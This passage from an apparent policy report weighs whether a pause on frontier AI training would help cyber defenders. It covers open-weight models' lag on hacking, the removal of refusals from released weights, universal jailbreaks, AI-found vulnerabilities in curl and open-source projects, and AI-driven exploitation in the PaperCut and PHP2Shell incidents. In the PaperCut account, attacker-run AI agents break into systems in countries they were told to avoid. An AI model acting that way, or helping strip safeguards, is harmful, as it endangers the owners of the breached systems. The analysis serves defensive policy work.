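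Epoch AI's latest measurement of the lag in hacking skill is close to the upper end of AISI's range. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, at the level of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a lag of 5.7 months for the older GLM-5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out, but the model was far behind at writing exploits.

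The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. Raschka calculates that it was then 64 days behind the closed frontier in general ability. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the intervening 29 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. AISI, Epoch AI and Irregular published their hacking results before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so their estimates of the lag may already be somewhat too long.

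But the leading closed models have also improved. AISI reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

Studies also differ in how many tokens they allow a model to use. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest models gained the most from larger token limits, and their results on simulated networks were probably still improving at 100 million tokens. A low limit therefore understates the closed models' lead. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance in its July study, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

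For serious attacks, the best current estimate of the lag seems to be six to seven months, because it rests on longer operations and on Epoch AI's newer measurement. Simple hacking skills spread faster. If the leading companies had stopped in December 2026, attackers might have had an open-weight equivalent by the middle of 2027. This is an extrapolation, and followers might slow down as they approached the frozen level, since they would have no newer models to learn from, or speed up because they knew exactly what was possible.

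There is much less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks. Scores on biology questions are a poor guide to how much a model would help someone in a laboratory, so the lag there could be quite different.

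### How capability spreads, and what a freeze would stop

The simplest route is for another developer to train an equally good model, which may not require starting from scratch. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026), Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's first large training run. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 33% on a hacking test, and K3.1 Pro scored 81% about three months later.

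If only the leaders froze, followers could continue such work. Even a worldwide freeze would have allowed the jump from 33% to 81% if it banned only new pretraining runs.

Developers can also use distillation, which means sending a strong model many questions and training a weaker model to produce similar answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. This is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible because the public versions of US models have safeguards against requests for exploits, so anyone copying their answers would collect few good examples. If the hypothesis is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open-weight models.

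Distillation would continue in a leaders-only freeze. A worldwide freeze could forbid it, but inspectors would find it hard to tell a developer collecting answers from a business with many ordinary questions. Limiting access to the strong model would help more, because developers without access could not collect its answers, though they could still use any they had already stored.

Attackers who stole a frontier model's weights would bypass the lag. No kind of freeze would prevent this, and a freeze might make theft more tempting, because a stolen model would remain one of the best instead of falling behind within months, as it normally would. Companies could use the pause to guard their models better, and access limits might help a little by reducing the number of places that hold a copy.

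A ban on training stronger models would also not forbid a developer from publishing the weights of a closed model it already has. One company that did so could end the lag for everyone, even if every developer in the world obeyed the freeze.

The last route is falling prices, which let more attackers afford a capability that already exists. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says that no other transformative technology in history has become cheaper so fast. The necessary equipment has also shrunk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

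Prices fall partly because developers train smaller models that do the work of larger ones. A worldwide freeze might allow this, since the smaller model would be no more capable than an existing one. If the rules forbade it, prices would still fall, but more slowly.

| Route | Leaders-only freeze | Worldwide freeze | Effect of adding access limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | Continues up to the frozen level | Stops if the rules cover post-training | Little |
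| Learning from a stronger model's outputs | Continues | Illegal but hard to detect | Large, except for answers already collected |
| Theft of weights | Continues | Continues | Perhaps a little |
| Publication of an existing closed model | Possible | Possible unless the rules forbid it | Stops it if the limits cover publication |
| Falling prices | Continue | Continue, perhaps more slowly | None for open-weight models |

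### Why safeguards on released weights do not last

Developers try to prevent misuse of closed models by training the model to refuse harmful requests, checking inputs and outputs with separate programs, and watching for suspicious customers and closing their accounts. Most of these protections are part of the service around the model, so a downloaded copy does not include them.

A model's refusal training is built into its weights, but AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Further training can weaken refusals while leaving the model's knowledge largely intact. Even without further training, refusals barely hindered AISI's tests of open-weight models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted prompts meant to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models might, but warned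 that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

Some attackers may get past the safeguards on a closed frontier model and get its help well before an open-weight model catches up. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can block a jailbreak once it learns of it.

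For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training data so that the model would learn less about hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this frank and unusual for a model launch. Constantin reports that the change cut the model's score on the hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the failure rate, but the model still did far better than Kimi K3.

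Removing the material probably had a limited effect because hacking draws on general programming skill. A model that can find and fix a mistake in a large program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Developers could remove more, but at some point the model would get worse at ordinary programming and defensive work. Someone with the weights, money and suitable data could also train some of the missing skill back in. That would take more effort than removing the model's refusals, so removing the material may deter casual users but not stop a well-funded group.

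Some people think the benefits of open weights outweigh the risk. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A freeze would limit how much better the gang's next model could be, but it would not make hospitals move faster.

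### More attacks with the same models

Attackers can do more harm with a frozen model if they can run more copies of it. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips can support grew 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which run agents more efficiently. If attackers' share of this capacity stayed the same, a group that could run 1,000 attempts one year could run 4,600 the next. If the model succeeded once in ten attempts, the group's successes would rise from 100 to 460.

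Repetition can also make up for poor reliability. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. At $85 each, those attempts would cost less than $1,900. Real attackers would do worse, because failed attempts can set off alarms and a model may fail for the same reason every time. Kimi K3 scored zero on the hardest level of ExploitBench, and more attempts might not have changed that.

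Attackers can also spend more on each attempt. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. GPT-5.3 Codex could at first complete half of the tasks that take about 3.1 hours. When it retried the tasks it had failed, with a limit of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. The model was the same, so a freeze on training would not have prevented the gain.

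Small groups can already afford some serious attack work at current prices. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The PaperCut campaign used hundreds of agents, which shows that at least one attacker already operates at scale.

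The number of chips is likely to keep growing. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or billions using cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could delay this. A freeze might make more chips available to run existing models, since companies could use the chips they had been using to train larger ones, but it might also lead companies to order fewer chips.

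Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a compute shortage is likely if current trends continue, especially for long agent tasks, and that it would raise the price of access to the best models. Attackers and defenders would then both have to pay more or use weaker models. Epoch AI expects smaller models to match today's best models quickly, which would make the shortage matter less to both sides. But developers would have to be free to train those smaller models.

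## Can defenders find and fix software flaws fast enough?

Defenders now find flaws much faster than they fix them, at least in software that volunteers maintain. By November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had listed almost 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source programs and knew of fixes for 629. Companies that search their own code seem to do much better. A freeze would give the volunteers more time, but they could finish only if the flaws that a given model can find eventually run out.

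### From a suspected flaw to a released fix

Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and almost all modern programs contain some. Its maintainers, the people who decide what goes into each new version, are often volunteers. After a possible flaw is found, someone has to confirm it is real and report it to the maintainers, who then write a fix and release a new version.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the maintainers of curl, a program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices, handled reports of security flaws. A security team of seven usually answered a new report within an hour, then took from hours to several days to decide whether it described a security problem. Most reports did not. For the few that did, the team agreed on a severity with the person who had reported the flaw, then wrote a first patch.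 The process ended with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

In 2025 curl's security team received three or four reports a week. During one stretch of October 2026 it received about ten a day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). If each report took half a day to assess, ten a day would occupy five people full time. Stenberg (2026) said in a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that reports rarely contain fixes, but that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. A tool that wrote perfect fixes would therefore save the team less time than one that reliably separated security flaws from harmless mistakes.

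A fix can also get stuck before release. Developers first add it to the main copy of the code, but many users run older versions, and someone has to adapt the fix for each of those. For curl's October release, this took 55 patches across three older versions (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 16 October 2026). The researcher Roi Nisimi looks for projects that have missed this step, leaving the fix in the main code but not in a released version. Attackers can look for these gaps too, and Bressers (2026) notes in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that the gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find.

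### What Project Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

Most of the evidence on open-source repair comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start with its Mythos Preview model. About 50 partners used the model on their own software, while Anthropic ran it on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms try to reproduce what the model finds, rate the severity and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends some reports without this check, often at the maintainers' request.

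Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals for May. The November totals come from Anthropic's public dashboard and cover all Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
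| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

Most of the suspected flaws are still waiting for review. Between May and November the firms reviewed about 27 a day. At that rate, the remaining 31,590 would take more than three years, even if Anthropic stopped searching. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reviewed reports had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

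Maintainers are also falling behind. Between May and November, the number of reports sent to them rose by 3,491, and the number of known fixes by 532. They seem to fix serious flaws first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but this is probably too optimistic because the average could only include flaws already fixed. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

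In May Anthropic could fairly say that maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before it publishes details. By November those 90 days had passed for every report in the May count. Even if all 629 known fixes were for flaws reported by May, about 60% of those 1,596 reports would still have had no known fix. Many may never get one, because most were sent without review and some were probably wrong or trivial.

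### Why the published counts disagree

The security company VulnCheck has published much lower figures for repair. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in September but only 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. The ledger holds a sealed record of each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a count of 217 fixes for November, only 15 more than in September, against almost 12,000 new findings.

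KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German trade site, compared the ledger's numbers with the dashboard's. The ledger marks 217 entries as "fixed". The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, so it is the better measure of repair. By that count, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws between September and November, which is still slow compared with the rate of new findings.

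VulnCheck also found that the ledger's duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670 in two months. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a "duplicate" is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise suggests that the headline total of suspected flaws is too high. VulnCheck seems to have misread it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. However, Garrity did identify 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. This is modest evidence that separate searches can find the same flaws, which helps defenders if they act on what they find.

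The share of findings that reviewers judged real, 94.2% in November, also needs careful interpretation. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the suspected flaws and were told to prioritize the serious ones, so the share may be lower among the rest. Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone already knew about it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because attackers could not normally reach that part of the code.

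Mythos Preview's severity ratings are more doubtful. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of them real but agreed that only 62.4% were serious. According to Garrity, among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity suspects that the model got only generic instructions for judging severity. Maintainers cannot use inflated ratings to decide which reports to read first.

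VulnCheck also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. This could mean that most of the flaws are of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic also has an interest in making its models look useful. Neither count includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products.

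### Why owners fix their own code faster

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Security scans a company's own programs and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Maintainers fixed 97 of the open-source flaws in about the first six weeks of Glasswing.

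Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to who does the repair. A company that scans its own code can assign paid staff who know what the code is for and whether an outsider could reach the faulty part. These staff also don't have to convince a stranger with a written report or negotiate a publication date. In open source, each of these steps may depend on a volunteer with a day job.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the owners' advantage. Anthropic has not published how many flaws Claude Security found in those three weeks, so outsiders cannot tell whether 2,100 was most of them or a small part. The customers are also many separate companies, each with its own staff, and they could start with whatever was easiest.

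Better reports might help volunteers too. KIberblick's publisher runs a small service that searches for software flaws. The service reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects and says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Its staff check every finding and attach a demonstration before sending it to maintainers. The service averaged eight reports per project, close to Glasswing's 7.5, so the number of reports alone does not explain the difference in fix rates. The checking probably helped, although the service may also have picked projects with responsive maintainers.

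Anthropic has moved partly in the opposite direction. Its OSS Scanner, which opened in October, sends reports to maintainers as soon as a model produces them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies the shortage of human reviewers as the bottleneck. Projects must sign up, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to those that already keep up with confirmed serious reports, which leaves out the projects with the largest backlogs.

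Money could buy some of the missing labour. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million for open-source security, but in credits for using Claude, which cannot pay maintainers for their time. Companies that depend on open-source code can also fix flaws in it themselves. Red Hat's Lightwell project had dealt with 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*.

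### How well AI-written fixes hold up

If AI could also write reliable fixes, the shortage of people would matter less. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted in real open-source programs and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced fixes for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. These systems used models from 2025, so current systems should do better.

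The simplest way to test a fix is to repeat the input that made the program crash and see whether it crashes again. But a fix can pass this test by disabling the feature that contained the flaw, or by blocking that one input while a slightly different one still triggers the flaw. Meta's AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 real flaws released in 2025, therefore also runs the repaired program on many new inputs and compares its behaviour with that of a version that human developers fixed. Many AI-written fixes that stopped the original crash failed these stricter checks.

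On 5 November 2026, the curl maintainers received a single email from OSS Scanner with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with a proposed patch. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a few patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. One report recommended replacing curl's correct method with an inferior one, which would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. Almost two weeks after the email, the maintainers had yet to deal with 11 of the reported problems.

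There was only one bad patch in 45 reports, but a project that accepted patches automatically would have added a flaw. Claude Security requires a person to approve each patch. Incomplete fixes are also risky because other people study them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, researchers run them through AI models to look for omissions and for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. An attacker could do the same without reporting the results.

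### Whether Mythos Preview found what older models could not

The effect of a freeze depends partly on whether the many new findings came from a better model or from more searching. If older models could have found most of these flaws, defenders could keep finding them during a freeze by searching more. If it took a new model, the next one might expose another set of flaws, and a freeze would keep both attackers and defenders from finding them.

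Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed finding flaws and developing exploits separately, and found a clear advance in developing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

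Epoch AI had no benchmark for discovering software flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models. In CyberGym, another benchmark, a model is given a description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. Models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic cites CyberGym as a test of finding vulnerabilities, but a good score is weak evidence that a model can find a flaw nobody has described.

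Epoch AI therefore counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations published. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending, since Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for running the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. The security company AISLE showed that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

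Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real, which saves reviewers' scarce time. The maintainers' complaints since then suggest that the improvement in severity ratings was limited.

On this evidence, a freeze would do relatively little to hold back defenders in finding flaws, because existing models are already good at it and more searching still finds more flaws. It would hold back attackers more in developing exploits, where new models have improved the most. But it would also hold back defenders' ability to confirm flaws automatically.

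### Do the flaws run out? The case of curl

curl is a useful test because so many people have already searched it. Its maintainers had used several AI scanners before Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on the code. The model reported five confirmed vulnerabilities. After hours of work the maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and Stenberg announced the result in May under the title *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, adding "yes, as in singular one". Three of the other four were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that the new model found more than earlier tools had. A stronger model had arrived, and there seemed to be almost nothing left for it to find.

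That impression did not last. Stenberg's post prompted a wave of research by others, and a release soon afterwards fixed 18 vulnerabilities, then a record for curl (AISLE, 2026). In late May, the maintainers guessed they might publish 55 CVEs in the whole year. In *Daniel's week* of 18 September 2026, Stenberg counted 45 published and at least 20 on the way.

The clearest test came in August. On the 24th, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could not find any more flaws and that OpenAI's Codex Security also listed none. AISLE then ran its own system on the same code and sent 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the maintainers accepted six as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. This is the company's own account, but Stenberg's posts and the published CVEs support the main facts. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains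 the stable releases of Linux, said he was seeing the same thing in Linux.

AISLE argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. The result fits that view, although Fort does not name the models AISLE used. It also fits the earlier evidence that better tools can greatly improve what a model finds. An empty list in August meant only that two particular search systems had stopped producing results.

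In October, curl rushed out a release to fix 24 vulnerabilities, one of them of high severity. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the maintainers had published only two others at that level since 2021, the latest in 2023. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026 credits Anthropic with finding the high-severity flaw, which the company reported within about two months of the empty list.

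Anthropic may have used a newer model, searched for longer or changed its harness. If finding the flaw required a newer model, a freeze in August would probably have kept it hidden from everyone. If it required only a longer search or a better harness, an attacker with the August model could have found it during a freeze, while curl's maintainers believed they were finished.

The November scan suggests some depletion, though. Of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was the report that had the problem backwards. Anthropic's scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Many recent reports describe strange combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and no user had ever run into most of the bugs in the November batch. The maintainers have become stricter about what they call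 a vulnerability, so some of these bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

curl's record suggests that serious flaws become rare well before minor ones run out. That would be enough for most purposes, since attackers gain little from a flaw that needs an absurd configuration. But the high-severity flaw of October shows that some serious flaws can remain. Reaching this point also took an exceptional amount of searching. AISLE's engineers alone accounted for 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year (Stenberg, 2026, *A curl audit by Aisle*), and few other projects have had as much scrutiny. Firefox, with 271 flaws fixed in one version, was probably at a much earlier stage, and most software has had no such search.

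### New flaws in new code

Even a complete search covers only the code that exists when it is run. Stenberg has noticed a steep rise in AI-assisted code submitted to curl. Some of it is good, but some contributors do not seem to understand what their agent has written. In October the maintainers began to limit each contributor to two open submissions at a time so they could check each one properly.

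Checking new code with the frozen model before release could help maintainers clear a backlog of flaws much sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program contains 200 flaws the model can find, its maintainers fix 20 a month, and new code adds 15 a month. They would need 40 months to clear the backlog. If they ran the model on all new code and caught 12 of the 15 new flaws before release, they would need about 12 months. The curl maintainers already scan their code this way with the best tools they can get. Anthropic expects that models like Mythos will eventually make software far more secure because developers can catch flaws before release.

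The illustration assumes that the maintainers keep going, which is not certain. In October Stenberg wrote that all of curl's key maintainers felt strained and overloaded and saw no end to the reports. Since 26 October they have handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, hoping that outsiders will help assess and fix the flaws. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before a fix comes out. Other projects are losing maintainers altogether. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that curl can use to encrypt internet connections, will stop work on it in April 2027. If nobody replaces them, curl may drop support for it that summer.

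## Can organisations install fixes and stop intrusions in time?

Many organisations take weeks to install a fix, and AI models can now turn some fixes into working exploits within hours. A freeze would not remove that ability, because the models that have it already exist, but it would prevent newer models from turning more fixes into exploits. Organisations could use the time to get faster at installing fixes. But some hospitals, factories and public bodies run equipment they cannot update quickly, or at all, so they have to stop intruders in other ways.

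### Why a fix reveals the flaw

Publishing a fix reveals where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the program before and after the change. An attacker still has to work out how to exploit the flaw, which used to take weeks and require skills that few people had. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. An organisation that installed fixes within a week or two was therefore often safe.

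Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much of this delay AI removes. They gave several Claude models the published fixes for 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. A model first had to crash the old version, to show it had found the flaw, and then turn the crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 flaws and exploits for eight. Its first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Firefox users waited 18 days for the release that contained the first of those fixes.

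The researchers then tested Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. It triggered 18 of them and wrote exploits for eight, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The work cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. The slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

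A real attack would cost more. The Windows exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine, and the Firefox test used one component instead of the whole browser. An attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. For the tests, Anthropic switched off the safeguards on the models it sells to the public, so ordinary customers could not easily repeat the results with those models.

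The models that Anthropic sells to the public did much worse. Opus 4.8 exploited two of the Firefox flaws, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each. Only Mythos Preview exploited any of the Windows flaws. A freeze before Mythos Preview would therefore have kept attackers from turning most of these fixes into exploits with AI. A freeze in December 2026 would come too late for that, since an open-weight model can already turn Firefox fixes into exploits for about $1,000 per release. It could still protect people against the flaws that Mythos Preview failed to exploit, more than half of the total, although the model would probably exploit some of them with longer runs or a better harness.

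The study also casts doubt on how organisations decide which fixes can wait. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues think that Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers can do. During a freeze, Microsoft could recalibrate its ratings against the frozen models, and they would stay useful for longer.

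### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that organisations use to manage and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026 it published an advisory about two flaws, and four days later an attacker began working on them. GreyNoise, which runs decoy systems to observe attackers, reconstructed what happened next.

The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model ran inside Codex, a harness made by OpenAI, but the attacker used none of OpenAI's models. The attacker started with an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August. The AI agents downloaded the versions of PaperCut before and after the fix, compared them and developed exploits. At the same time, they listed organisations that might be running the old version, and by 16:26 they had about 1,000 addresses. At 18:39, just under four hours after the start, they broke into a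 real system in Australia. By 21:00 the attacker had full control of that organisation's network.

The main campaign began at 08:30 the next morning. Hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. That afternoon they found and fixed a bug in their own tools without help. The last break-in came on the afternoon of 2 September, six days after PaperCut's advisory. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised systems in 48 countries, belonging to 395 organisations it could name and some it could not. Almost half of the systems were in education, probably because so many schools and universities use PaperCut.

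The attacker took full control of only 12 organisations, about 3% of those named. This does not prove that the other networks had good internal defences, because GreyNoise says the attacker left many victims alone for days after breaking in. When the attacker did take full control, the process lasted between 5 and 144 minutes. The agents also collected login details from 280 of the 440 systems, and the attacker could use these details later or pass them on.

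Ordinary precautions stopped some of the damage. At least one target used a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach the server, and the agents failed to get past it. The owners of some of the networks that the attacker took over completely had not installed fixes from 2021.

The attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but they broke into systems in several of those countries anyway. Such unreliability would be a serious problem for a company that let AI agents install fixes, but it seems to have done this attacker little harm.

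Organisations that installed the fix within four days were safe from this campaign. Four days is tight for a school with one technician, and the deadline would have been much tighter if the attacker had started work on 27 August. A freeze at that point would not have prevented the campaign, because anyone could already run a model good enough to carry it out.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 some attackers exploited flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, before a fix was available. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs remained unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In August 2026 researchers used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit two of PHP's flaws after all. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*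 (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paid for the audit. The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, affected every version of PHP from the previous decade and more, and could let an outsider take over a web server without a password.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fixes early and planned to publish them on 21 October. The day before, someone leaked details on a public forum. French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the fixes, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026).

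Amazon's account, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), shows that at least one attacker knew about the flaws before the leak. MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy systems, recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before publication. More attempts followed between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC on 21 October, before the fixes came out at 14:00. These differed enough for Amazon to suspect several attackers. Amazon does not know how the first attacker learned about the flaws, or whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real website.

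Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before publication, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions. Few owners could react that fast. *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), a security company's newsletter, cites an estimate by the firm Qualys that owners had updated 199,000 of about 156 million PHP installations, or 0.13%, within 12 hours.

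No wave of break-ins followed, though one had seemed likely. By 28 October GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded 209,276 attempts, of which two succeeded, both by the same attacker against decoys that GreyNoise had left vulnerable. Defiant, which protects more than 5 million WordPress sites, had not confirmed any break-ins by 22 October. The flaws were hard to exploit on a busy server. One researcher recorded 35 successes, but on a test server deliberately set up to make exploitation easier, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

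*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls after hitting targets in four countries. Dream Research, which uncovered what seems to be the same campaign, later put the total at 25 servers and thought the attackers were Chinese and had used AI. The danger may grow, because the head of the security company Trail of Bits says the company has an unreleased exploit that works against standard configurations under load.

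Whittaker says the damage was limited because the largest hosts had their fixes early and the flaws were difficult to exploit. A freeze would help keep such flaws difficult to exploit. The 2024 judgement that nobody could exploit these bugs held only until someone looked again with a better tool. If models stopped improving, maintainers could rely on such judgements for longer, and the owners of old PHP servers would have more time before a working exploit became common. This protection would be incomplete, because attackers could still run existing models for longer.

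### Exploitation overtook patching before AI agents existed

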